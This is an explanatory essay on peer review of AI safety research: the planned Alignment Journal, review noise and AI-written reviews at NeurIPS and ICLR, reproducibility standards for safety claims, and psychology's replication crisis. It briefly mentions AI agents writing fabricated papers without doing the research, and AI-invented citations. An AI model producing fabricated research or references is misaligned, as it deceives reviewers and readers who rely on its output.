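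The organisers also warn that editors might favour their friends, that money might crowd out goodwill, and that other academics might see the scheme as a way for researchers to pocket charitable donations. Many government researchers, including most of those at the UK's AI Security Institute, can't accept payment. The journal would offer to donate their fee to charity, but the organisers admit this is a much weaker incentive. Losing these reviewers would hurt the journal because they have technical knowledge and work outside the AI industry.

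### Where AI would help

Authors and reviewers may use language models freely, but they remain responsible for what they submit. The Alignment Journal is also developing its own tools. The most advanced plan is for software that looks for faults an editor can confirm quickly, such as a mathematical slip or a wrong fact, before the paper goes to reviewers. At first the software would only give the editor a list of possible faults. If the software proves accurate, the journal might automatically return flagged papers to their authors and ask them to deal with the faults before resubmitting.

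Reviewers may also get an AI-written report on the paper, which costs about $30, but only after they submit their own. The editors want to keep reviewers from all anchoring on the same AI report.

A trial at the AAAI-26 conference supports giving AI the narrow checks. All 22,977 papers that went to full review received one AI-written review without a score. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures. The biggest lead was for spotting technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to +2. The most common complaint was weak judgement about novelty and significance. Only 13.8% of the reviewers surveyed said the AI review had changed their evaluation. The survey was voluntary, and a good rating doesn't prove that the errors were real. In a separate test, the AAAI team planted known errors in 120 accepted papers. The full system's detection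 rate was on average 21 percentage points higher than that of a single prompt.

AI may matter more for finding reviewers. Some existing matching software relies mainly on citations to learn which topics are related, so it can fail to match two groups that study the same problem but use different terms. A language model might suggest that they review each other's work. The organisers have only favourable anecdotes so far, but an editor can dismiss a bad suggestion in a few seconds.

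### What the journal would turn away

Editors will judge papers on correctness, insight and value. A correct paper must have sound proofs, methods and arguments, and must make its more serious caveats more prominent. An insightful paper improves the principled understanding of intelligent systems. To meet the standard for value, a paper should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. Editors will rate work lower on both correctness and value if it is hard to reproduce, and the reviewer abstract should warn readers if the authors have withheld code or data.

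The Alignment Journal also wants claims that would still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark (a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems). A finding that one chatbot lies in 5% of a team's tests would probably fail this criterion by itself, but a proof that a whole class of training methods can't rule out lying would probably pass.

Editors will normally reject without review:

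- benchmark and dataset papers;
- evaluations of what a model can or tends to do, if they bring no theoretical or conceptual advance;
- interpretability results that describe a model's inner workings but make no formal claim about what anyone can conclude from them;
- attacks and defences that don't engage with theory.

Much of the evidence that companies cite when they release a model is of the second kind. The journal's scope does include "rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in frontier AI systems", and how much of this evidence it reviews will depend largely on how editors apply that phrase. Papers on governance are unlikely to get a review for now.

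The editors ask for more negative results, including counterexamples, impossibility theorems and refutations of published work. This is valuable because refutations often struggle to find a publisher. But when a reader asked about replications of experiments, an organiser replied that the journal did not yet plan to support them. He wanted a narrow, theoretical scope at launch, and personally thought replication mattered less in machine learning than in the physical sciences. A team that reruns a company's safety test and gets a different result might therefore have nowhere to submit it.

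Another reader proposed accepting experiments based on their design, before anyone knows the results, so that disappointing findings still get published. Riedel agreed that selective reporting is a problem, but doubted that one journal could fix it by requiring researchers to register their experiments in advance, since authors could publish elsewhere. He also thought the requirement was too cumbersome for exploratory work.

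### How independent is it?

The eight senior editors have authority over the journal's scholarly decisions, which for now they are to make by consensus. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and Andrew Saxe, who works on neuroscience and machine learning at University College London. Two other editors, Vanessa Kosoy and Daniel Murfet, direct research at alignment organisations. The seven advisers include Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon; Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won a Fields Medal in 2026; and Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, two of the best-known alignment researchers.

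This group is broader than the Alignment Forum's regulars, and the organisers also want reviewers from neighbouring disciplines. A statistician with a university post can say a proof is wrong without worrying about the next alignment grant. But some of the academics have ties to AI companies. Van Roy leads a team at Google DeepMind, and Tsimerman does research on OpenAI's safety team.

The journal's funding comes from inside the field. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools donations, paid for the first year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added more. NTT Research, Riedel's employer, contributes in kind. The journal's legal sponsor, Principles of Intelligence, is also the parent organization of ILIAD and a research fellowship. MacKinlay and Riedel said openly that they expected the funders to influence how the journal develops, though they also want it to become an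 independent non-profit.

Dunbar and Aaronson's paper shows how closely connected people in this field are. It proposes a way to study a conjecture from the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. Aaronson later joined the journal's first group of advisers, and Christiano is now an adviser too. The ODYSSEY reviewer still called the main result straightforward, but did so anonymously.

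When a reader asked about money from AI companies, Riedel answered that the risk of bias, and of seeming biased, outweighed the benefit. He thought that if the journal took such money, it would at least have to print a disclosure on every paper by an employee of the donor and make sure the editor and reviewers were unbiased. He was more open to personal gifts from current or former employees. Disclosure and checks for bias seem sensible even without company money, since company researchers already help run the journal and may submit to it. In April the organisers still had to settle a policy on conflicts of interest. By September they had created the role of ombudsman for an adviser who can hear complaints against the editors.

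Reviewers from other disciplines should be most useful for checking whether a paper is correct. They will have less say over whether it is valuable, because that test depends on what alignment researchers want to read. The organisers acknowledge that the list of preferred topics follows the editors' expertise, so an assumption shared by the whole board could go unchallenged even when several excellent mathematicians review the paper.

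The editors can refuse to publish a paper until its authors answer an objection. But they have this power only over people who submit, and a company that wants to avoid their questions can publish its safety claims on its own website.

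## NeurIPS and ICLR: what conference review catches and misses

In machine learning, conferences do the job that journals do in most other sciences. NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) are two of the largest, and safety papers go through the same review there as papers on image recognition. Unlike the Alignment Journal, both have been making decisions for years. NeurIPS has twice tested how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper.

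### How a paper gets in

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the four-month review process at NeurIPS 2021. Authors removed their names from their papers and filled in a checklist on topics such as reproducibility and research ethics. Nearly every paper had at least three reviews when its authors saw them. The authors had a week to reply, and then the reviewers discussed the paper. Each area chair handled a batch of papers, summarizing the reviews and recommending decisions. Senior area chairs compared recommendations across batches and helped the four program chairs make the final decisions. The conference accepted 2,334 of 9,122 submissions.

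More than 8,000 reviewers took part without pay. They were expected to read and evaluate papers and join the discussions, but not to rerun experiments.

ICLR's process is similar, but submissions and reviews are public online, so outsiders can examine the reviewers' work as well as the authors'. Rejected papers stay online too, with the authors' names on them.

### Two committees for the same paper

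In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) look back at the first experiment, which they ran as program chairs of NeurIPS 2014. They picked about 10% of the submissions at random and sent each one to two separate committees. Before the results came in, Cortes guessed that the committees would disagree on 25% of the papers, and Lawrence guessed 20%.

The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They gave each chosen paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then made a copy of the paper and split the area chairs and reviewers at random between the two copies. The committees didn't know a second copy existed. In both years, a paper got in if either committee wanted it, unless someone found a fatal flaw.

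| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Papers in disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Acceptances that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |

The last two rows describe the same decisions. Most submissions fail, and two committees that reject the same weak paper count as agreeing, so the overall disagreement looks modest. Among acceptances it is much higher. Suppose each committee accepts a share *p* of the papers and they disagree on a share *d*. For every 100 papers, the two committees together hand out 200*p* acceptances. Each disagreement involves exactly one acceptance, so the other committee contradicts 100*d* of them. The contradicted share is

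*d* / 2*p*.

In 2021 *d* was 0.230 and *p* averaged 0.227, which gives about 51%. The same reasoning for rejections gives *d* / 2(1 − *p*), so a paper that NeurIPS rejected had about a 15% chance of acceptance by another committee.

If two committees had each accepted 22.7% of papers by lottery, they would have disagreed on 35.1% of the papers, and each would have rejected 77.3% of the papers the other accepted. The real committees disagreed only about a third less often than that.

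Some of the disagreements were mild. Area chairs could mark a decision as borderline, and the disagreement rate falls from 23.0% to 16.0% if a borderline acceptance counts as agreeing with a rejection and a borderline rejection counts as agreeing with an acceptance. However, the 23.0% figure treats 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the reviews as agreements. Excluding them raises the rate to 26.6%. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite decisions.

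Accepting fewer papers would not have made the conference's decisions more consistent. The two 2021 committees chose 29 and 25 papers for the talks and highlighted slots that NeurIPS reserves for its best work, but they agreed on only three.

Both experiments predate ChatGPT, so they can't show how consistent reviewers are now. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise in ICLR reviewing from 2017 to 2025 without duplicating any papers. With three reviewers per paper, its simulation produces about as much disagreement as the 2021 experiment found, which is a reason to take the method seriously.

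### Disagreement and error

Reviewers judge whether a paper's claims have convincing evidence and whether its findings are new and important, so two committees can agree that a proof is sound and still disagree about whether the result matters. The experiments therefore don't show that conference review fails to catch mistakes half the time.

Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much of a review score reflects the reviewer's personal opinion. They modeled each score as the sum of the paper's quality, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. Across roughly 6,000 scores, the variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for harshness, quality explains 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or about half, of the variation. This fits the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores.

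"Quality" in this model means whatever the reviewers of a paper have in common. If they all overlook the same bug and give the paper high marks, it counts as high quality in the model. Cortes and Lawrence make a related point that committees would agree perfectly but still choose badly if they accepted papers based on the number of references. Cortes and Lawrence also see some value in inconsistency, because a kind of paper that one group of reviewers always dislikes may get a fair hearing from another.

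The 2021 experiment provides a little evidence about errors. Of the 203 papers on which the committees split, the chairs rejected four for what they considered a fatal flaw. One committee had recommended all four and picked one of them for a highlighted slot. The committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal in two more papers, which got in after meeting conditions. So one committee sometimes accepted a paper that another thought fatally flawed, but this accounts for very few of the disagreements. Nobody knows how many flaws both committees missed, because the chairs would have needed papers with known errors to find out.

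Reviewers agreed even less about ethics. One set of committees flagged 23 papers for ethical review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Whether a researcher was asked about work that could help an attacker may therefore have depended on which committee reviewed the paper.

Review looks more effective as a filter when judged by citations. Seven years after NeurIPS 2014, the accepted papers' review scores had no significant correlation with their citations. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at picking out the best ones, though citations don't measure correctness.

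### Errors that reviewers can't see on the page

Data leakage is one error that review can miss. It occurs when information that a model should not have during a test gets into its training. For example, a team might build a detector for dishonest answers and split 10,000 questions at random into a training set and a test set. If many of the questions are rewordings of each other, the detector can score well on the test by memorizing questions from the training set. The paper will report a high score on "held-out" questions, and a reader will see nothing wrong.

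Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, surveyed fields that had adopted machine learning and collected published papers in which other researchers had found leakage. Their survey shows that reviewers in many fields had missed the same mistake. When they corrected several studies that predicted civil wars, the complex models no longer outperformed much older statistical methods. The survey can't be used to estimate an error rate for NeurIPS or ICLR, because it covered applied science and started from known errors.

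A reviewer who receives only the manuscript is badly placed to catch such mistakes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, cite an audit of two AI systems that carry out research and write it up. The auditors built a test set of cases with problems such as leakage, misused metrics and results picked after the fact. Detection accuracy rose from 53.7% with the manuscript alone to 81.5% with the files from the research process. The gain is large, though the cases were artificial, so the exact figures may not carry over to human research.

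Releasing code solves only part of the reproducibility problem. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or records of past runs needed to reproduce a result.

### Reviewing at today's volume

Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. ICLR's 2026 round drew 19,525 valid submissions, according to the retrospective by ICLR (2026). Its 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four each, and the conference accepted 5,355 papers.

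ICLR publishes its reviews, so outsiders can estimate how many were written by AI. Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, did this after a researcher offered a bounty for the analysis. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that the software classified 15,899 reviews as entirely AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Authors seem to have relied on AI less than reviewers did, since the software classified 61% of submissions as mostly human-written.

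False alarms probably can't explain the headline number. The same software classified none of ICLR's reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, as fully AI-generated. Pangram puts the software's error rate on human text at about 1 in 10,000. Even a rate of 1 in 100 would produce only about 760 false alarms among 76,000 reviews.

Separating a generated review from a heavily edited one is harder. A reviewer who isn't confident in English may read a paper closely, write rough notes and have a chatbot turn them into prose. Another may upload the paper and paste in whatever comes back. ICLR allowed help with spelling and grammar, but having a model write the whole review could violate its code of ethics. The software classifies the wording, which is weak evidence of who did the thinking. Pangram's control test doesn't show whether the software can tell edited reviews from generated ones, because reviewers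 in 2022 had no chatbot to edit their notes.

Emi argues that reviewers are handing over the judgment too, since reviews with more AI text gave higher scores. That is plausible, but reviewers weren't randomly assigned AI help, so those who rely on chatbots may already be less demanding or may have received better papers. Pangram would also profit if conferences adopted AI detection, as its post recommends.

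The conferences have been cautious with detectors of AI-generated text. In November 2025 ICLR (2025) promised to act against suspect submissions only if an area chair or senior area chair found concrete evidence. For reviews, the chairs ran two detectors and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had classified as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs treated the warning as one sign of poor quality. Reviewers who repeatedly submit poor reviews are removed from the reviewer pool.

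The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) relies partly on "reciprocal" reviewers, who review in return for having their own work considered. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, to punish 398 of these reviewers for breaking its rules on AI use. Few other checks described so far penalize careless reviewers.

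ICLR also had a leak that year, which exposed reviewers to pressure that anonymity is meant to prevent. Someone exploited a flaw in the OpenReview website and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for many submissions. Reports of threats, harassment and attempted collusion followed, and some reviewers felt pressure to change their scores. The chairs froze the discussion, restored the scores from before the authors' replies, and gave every paper a new area chair.

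For 2027, ICLR allows each author to appear on at most 20 papers, and at most one of those may lack an author qualified to review for the conference. In 2026 about a fifth of submissions had no such author. The organisers rejected a quarter of those without review and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate. They admit that the rule on qualified authors may tempt reviewers to add their names to papers they did not work on.

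### Invented references

References are among the easiest parts of a paper to check, and reviewers often don't check them. GPTZero, another company that sells detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* lists 100 references with invented titles, authors or other details. They appear in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned, although the page's introduction gives the number as 51. At least three reviewers had read each paper.

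Some of the invented citations were crude. One paper cited work by "John Doe and Jane Smith", and another cited "Firstname Lastname and Others". Other citations gave a real paper's title with the wrong authors, which is much harder to notice.

GPTZero's software flags every reference it can't find online, including obscure but genuine ones. The company says a human expert confirmed each of the 100. Even then, it takes some judgment to decide whether AI invented a reference or a person garbled it. One listed paper's research team replied that a mistake had occurred when they generated the entry, and supplied the reference they had meant. The 100 are only a selection from the hundreds GPTZero says it found, so 1% is not a reliable estimate for the whole conference.

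Papers at conferences other than NeurIPS also cite works that don't exist. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined every paper from three computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025, including their workshops, and found nearly 300 with at least one such citation. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference.

A fake reference shows that neither the authors nor the reviewers checked the entry, though it doesn't make the paper's main result wrong. Checking the statistics takes far longer, so this should worry anyone who assumes that reviewers did that.

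This kind of error is at least easy to fix. GPTZero had earlier found more than 50 invented references in submissions to ICLR 2026, and says it is now working with ICLR on future rounds. In the 2026 round, the chairs used software to check the references in every submission. It raised many false alarms, such as when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs checked the flagged references, then the program chairs checked them all again. At least three people looked at each flagged paper. ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference, and authors could appeal.

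### Would AI reviewers do better?

If so many reviewers already use AI, a conference could openly let AI write the reviews. The boldest evidence for this comes from Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard, who run rapidPeer, a service that pays scholars well to review drafts before authors send them to a journal. According to Inside Higher Ed, they expected their study to justify using human reviewers, but the results went against their own service.

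Researchers took 134 human reviews of 124 papers submitted between 2019 and 2026 and had Anthropic's Claude Opus write a matching review for each one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged the pairs and preferred the AI review every time. Three former editors of leading journals judged ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review in 87% of cases, or 26 of 30 verdicts if each editor judged all ten. The AI reviews also had higher average ratings on all seven criteria, which included methods, weaknesses and use of sources.

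Ten pairs is a small sample, but a more serious problem is that the judges did not have the papers, as the political scientist Musgrave points out. They could tell whether a criticism was clear and specific, but not whether it was true. A fluent review that criticises a mistake that isn't in the paper could easily win. GPT-5.5 may also have favoured the style of another AI model. King and Worthington mention this tendency but did not test for it, which they could have done by having AI reword the human reviews without changing their content.

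Musgrave also objects that the seven scoring criteria reward a review for covering everything, whereas an editor may learn more from a reviewer who ignores the small faults and explains the fatal one. Some of his objections came from Claude Opus 5.5, which he had asked to review the study. He thought its review was good, but he does not want AI reviews to replace human judgment.

Liu and colleagues gave AI reviewers a harder test, using fabricated papers that AI agents had written without doing any of the research. The reviewers accepted up to 82% of them. Some raised concerns about integrity but still gave scores high enough for acceptance. The planted-error test at the AAAI conference is more encouraging about AI as an assistant, but it measured only whether AI could find flaws, not whether it would reject a paper because of them.

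King and Worthington worry that science might become more uniform if every journal relied on AI, which tends towards conventional ideas. King also asked whether OpenAI and Anthropic should decide what counts as good science. For safety research this would be a direct conflict of interest, since the companies' models would be reviewing papers about models from the same companies.

### Making safety claims reproducible

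In May 2026, four Oxford researchers proposed reproducibility standards for the papers where a missed error could do the most harm. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) object that authors often release the code and test data for a minor result, while a claim that a powerful model is safe may rest on a summary. They note that no major developer adequately reports how much its training data overlap with its tests, so outsiders can't rule out that test data leaked into training.

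The rule would cover papers that use their results to argue that a very capable model is below a danger threshold, has adequate safeguards, or is fit for release. A bare test score would not count, but the line is blurry because the proposal's list of safety claims includes the plain statement that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts. The rule would also cover any paper that tests a model for certain dangerous abilities, such as helping to build biological weapons or copying itself, whatever the results.

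Such papers would have to include a *claim inventory* that lists, for each safety claim, the evidence needed to evaluate it, who may see that evidence, and what remains uncertain. They would also have to give the model version tested and the test conditions. For example, a company that switched off a model's safeguards for a test could not present the result as a finding about the product without disclosing that.

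The proposal has three levels of disclosure, which it illustrates with an imaginary paper about a model called Frontier-7B:

| Tier | Who sees the evidence | What the claim can support | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Everyone | A normal scientific conclusion | Refusals on a public test rose from 71% to 94% |
| 2. Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | A strong but qualified conclusion | The model stayed below a danger threshold on 2,400 secret prompts |
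| 3. Restricted | Nobody outside | Background only | Ninety days of monitoring showed no escalation in incidents |

Public release is the default. Authors who choose tier 3 may still mention the result, but they can't use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release. Reviewers can challenge the choice of tier.

In the first year, NeurIPS would put five questions on its existing checklist without creating a new panel. In the second, a panel of five to seven academics and staff from government AI institutes would examine confidential evidence for at most five papers. Panel members would have to step aside from any paper whose authors they had worked with in the past five years. In the third year, accepted papers would carry a label showing their tier, and NeurIPS could reject a paper whose authors had claimed secrecy in bad faith.

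Companies might stop submitting, but Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that companies already mix public reports with redactions and private access for trusted outsiders, so they would mainly have to put existing practice into a standard form. They also argue that readers learn something about a claim if the company can't show its evidence even to a confidential panel, and they think companies want the legitimacy that peer review gives.

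This is a good defence of the standard, but it doesn't show that companies would accept it. NeurIPS took four months to review papers in 2021, and a company that wants to release a model next week has no reason to wait when it can publish its own safety report. The rule would have more influence on researchers who want academic credit, and on research that safety reports cite later. It would also stop anyone from presenting a NeurIPS acceptance as proof that reviewers had examined evidence they never saw.

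The first stage looks worth trying whether or not companies cooperate, because it takes most authors only a few minutes. The second stage could be a bottleneck because few people can judge a test of bioweapons knowledge. Many of those people have also worked with the companies.

Even a strict rule before publication would let some errors through, and machine-learning conferences have no regular place for papers that correct earlier ones. In 2025, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues proposed adding a "refutations and critiques" track, in a position paper that NeurIPS accepted for an oral presentation. Vishwarupe and colleagues see the track and a pre-publication rule as complementary, since fewer claims should need refuting later if outsiders can examine them early.

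Unlike a forum comment, a paper in such a track would count as a publication when a critic applies for a job. The track might also help researchers with failed replications, which the Alignment Journal does not yet plan to accept. It would still need reviewers, who would probably disagree about refutations as often as they do about other papers. A critic who wants to refute a company's safety claim would first need the test prompts and access to the model.

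## Psychology: published findings that failed when repeated

Psychologists had established journals and peer review, but for a long time they too had few places to publish a refutation. This became hard to ignore in 2011, when the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, one of the field's most respected journals, printed a paper reporting evidence that students could sense the future.

### A paper that met the standards

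*Feeling the Future* (Bem, 2011) reported nine experiments on more than 1,000 people. In the first, 100 Cornell students saw two curtains on a screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the picture and its position only after each guess. The students located erotic pictures 53.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%, and did no better than chance with other pictures. In the eighth experiment, students took a surprise memory test on 48 words and then practised 24 of them, picked at random. On the test, they had remembered slightly more of the words they would later practise than of the other 24.

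Eight of the nine experiments gave a significant result, which in psychology usually means a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if there is no real effect.

Four reviewers approved Bem's paper on ESP. According to Carey (2011), in *Journal's Paper on ESP Expected to Prompt Outrage*, all were social psychologists who would have known whose work they were reading, and none was a leading statistician. The journal's editor said they found that the paper met editorial standards even though "there was no mechanism by which we could understand the results". They may well have been right about the standards, since LeBel and Peters (2011) judged that Bem's methods and reporting matched or exceeded what the field accepted. That was more worrying than a careless review, because other psychologists were using the same methods to support claims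 that nobody found strange.

Some of the weak points are visible in the paper. Bem used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in only one direction and so halve the p-value. Doubling his p-values leaves six experiments significant instead of eight. He set a minimum of 100 participants per experiment, but the ninth, which had the largest effect, had 50. The first experiment pooled 40 sessions of one design with 60 of another. Under the heading "The File Drawer", he described personality measures that had predicted nothing and a small experiment that had found nothing. None of this proves that he picked his analyses after seeing the data, but readers could not rule it out.

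Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, a psychologist at the University of Amsterdam, and three colleagues published a rebuttal, *Why psychologists must change the way they analyze their data*, in the same issue. They reanalysed the results with a Bayesian test, which compares how well the data fit a real effect versus no effect, and called the evidence weak to nonexistent.

Other critics repeated the memory experiment in three departments, using Bem's own software and 50 students each time. Ritchie, Wiseman and French (2012) describe what happened in *Replication, replication, replication*. All three attempts failed to reproduce Bem's result. The journal that had printed Bem's paper rejected theirs without review because it did not publish replications, whether successful or not. After a couple more quick rejections, the *British Journal of Psychology* sent the paper to two reviewers. One wanted it published.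 The other found no technical fault but worried that sceptical experimenters had influenced the students, and the editors asked for a fourth study run by a believer in psychic powers. Ritchie, Wiseman and French withdrew the paper. It later appeared in *PLoS ONE* as *Failing the Future* (2012), with a combined p-value of 0.83.

FORRT's *Feeling the future*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists eight attempts to repeat Bem's work, of which seven failed and one had mixed results. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* eventually published one of the failures, in 2012. Bem later joined a study by believers and sceptics that found no effect. Replication Index's *Why the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology Should Retract Article* (2018) quotes the team's conclusion that earlier positive findings might come from known biases in method.

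### How to find an effect that isn't there

A researcher who runs one test of a non-existent effect has a 5% chance of a significant result. If 20 laboratories each run that test, the chance that at least one gets a significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. That laboratory publishes its result, and the others do not. This is selective reporting, and a single researcher can do the same within one study by measuring several outcomes and reporting only the one that was significant.

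Flexible analysis is harder to spot. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated 15,000 experiments in which there was nothing to find, and let an imaginary researcher make some very ordinary choices after seeing the data:

| Choice | False positives |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Use either of two related measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add ten people per group if the first 20 show nothing | 7.7% |
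| Adjust for gender, or look for an effect that differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and keep or drop any one | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Suppose psychologists test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true, and detect a true effect 80% of the time. With a 5% false-positive rate, they publish 80 true findings and 45 false ones. With a 60.7% rate, they publish about 546 false findings, which is more than five for every true one even if they detect all 100 true effects.

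Simmons and his colleagues also ran a real experiment, in which 20 students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.04).

Published findings can fail to replicate even when no one has committed fraud. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) admitted that they and many researchers they knew had dropped measures, conditions or participants to reach statistical significance. People considered this about as wrong as jaywalking, but simulations persuaded the three that it was closer to robbing a bank.

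### A hundred studies, repeated

These simulations showed how bad the literature could be, but someone still had to measure how bad it was. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) describes how 270 researchers repeated 100 studies between 2011 and 2014, drawn from the 2008 issues of three leading journals. To limit cherry-picking, the project at first offered replication teams only the first 20 articles from each journal, and released ten more at a time when the remaining articles proved hard to match with a team. By default, a team repeated the last experiment in the article. Most teams had the original materials, and the original authors could criticise the design before anyone collected data.

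Ninety-seven percent of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications of those results were significant in the same direction. The average effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.40 in the original studies to 0.20 in the replications. The replication rate was 25% in social psychology and 50% in cognitive psychology.

Nearly two thirds of the replications failed, but some of those original findings may still have been true. The team estimated that its replications had on average a 92% chance of detecting the original effects if those effects were as large as published. If a true effect is only half as large, a study designed to detect the published effect 92% of the time will succeed only about 39% of the time. So the replications could have failed this often even if every original effect was real but half as strong as reported. Smaller effects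 probably don't explain every failure, because the p-values of the failed replications were spread almost evenly, as they would be if many had no effect to detect.

Other measures of success produced different results. The replication teams thought that 39% of the effects had replicated. The original estimate fell within the replication's margin of error 47% of the time. When the team pooled each original with its replication, 68% of the effects were significant, but that figure is trustworthy only if the original results were unbiased, which is in dispute.

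Each study was repeated only once, so nobody can rule out that a particular finding failed because the new participants or setting differed in some way that mattered. But such differences seem a weak explanation for the whole gap. Replication success had little to do with the replication team's expertise and a lot to do with the strength of the original evidence. When the original p-value was below 0.001, 63% of replications succeeded, compared with two out of eleven when it was above 0.04. This is what one would expect if researchers had pushed many borderline results past the threshold for statistical significance.

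The 100 studies may not represent psychology as a whole. It was harder to find teams to repeat studies that needed macaques, brain scanners or eye trackers, so the sample leans towards cheap experiments.

### Accepting the plan before the results

In 2012 the psychologist Daniel Simons proposed a journal of replications that would review each study's method and analysis plan before anyone ran it, and publish the results whatever they were. Registered reports apply this idea to new research as well. Reviewers read the introduction and methods first. If they approve, the journal promises to publish the paper as long as the authors carry out the plan, so neither side gains anything from a significant result. In ordinary preregistration, the authors file a dated plan, much as drug researchers register a trial. This is weaker because a journal can still reject a dull result.

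Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers chosen at random. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

Authors chose the format themselves, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Someone who wants to recheck a doubtful finding or test an unlikely hypothesis has good reason to want a guarantee of publication first. Careful researchers may also choose it more often. Scheel and her colleagues call reduced bias only "a plausible factor".

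But self-selection into registered reports can't explain the 96%. If studies detect true effects 80% of the time, then even a field whose hypotheses were all true would support only 80% of them. Reaching 96% without any selection would require researchers who are almost never wrong, running studies that almost never miss. At the same 80%, the registered reports' figure implies that a share *t* of their hypotheses were true, where

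0.8*t* + 0.05(1 − *t*) = 0.44.

This gives *t* = 0.52, which seems a much more believable success rate for people testing new ideas.

### Did the reforms help?

A lower share of positive results means that more failures get into print. Researchers still have to repeat the remaining positive results to find out whether they are more reliable.

The largest recent attempt to repeat published findings is SCORE, a programme on the credibility of social science that involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Its replication paper, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), tested 274 positive claims from 164 papers and replicated 151 of the claims (55.1%).

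This rate is higher than 36%, but it is poor evidence of progress. The papers came from 54 journals across the social sciences, including economics and criminology, and were published from 2009 to 2018, so many predate the reforms. The replications also had more statistical power than those of 2015. The median effect fell by 60%, from 0.25 to 0.10, while the average effect in the earlier project fell by half. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers repeat only positive results, because results inflated by chance are more likely to be positive. The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen ways of scoring it. Tim Parker, a biologist who was not involved, told Zimmer (2026) that the low rate was in line with earlier, smaller studies.

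A proper test of the reforms would use the same method to repeat studies from the same journals and topics, some published before the reforms and some after. SCORE was not designed to do this, so the case for the reforms still rests mostly on the arithmetic of false positives and on comparisons like the one by Scheel and her colleagues.

Researchers who cite the reforms may also not all follow them. Simmons and colleagues looked at 23 articles in three journals that cited their disclosure rules. Only four cited the rules for disclosing everything they required. Articles most often cited the rule requiring at least 20 people per group, and some authors had collected 21. Simmons and colleagues now considered that rule the least important and its minimum "comically low".

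### Who forced the change

Most of the critics were psychologists. Simmons and his colleagues were insiders who worked at business schools, and the researchers behind the 2015 project said they studied psychology because it was their own discipline. Even the statistical critics of Bem whom Carey names, such as Wagenmakers and Jeffrey Rouder, were psychologists who were unusually strong in statistics. These critics were challenging findings by others in their own profession.

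The three credit two embarrassments for the field, Bem's paper and the exposure of the serial fraudster Diederik Stapel, with making colleagues ready to listen. They also thank Norbert Schwarz, a professor who denounced their article at a conference and then in an email to several thousand people, because anyone who wanted to follow the dispute had to read the article.

Journals could enforce new rules but did so unevenly. *Psychological Science* and another journal soon required authors to disclose their methods. By the time of the 2018 account, none of the American Psychological Association's top journals required this. The board of the *Journal of Consumer Research* rejected the idea because it might dull "some of the joy scholars may find in their craft".

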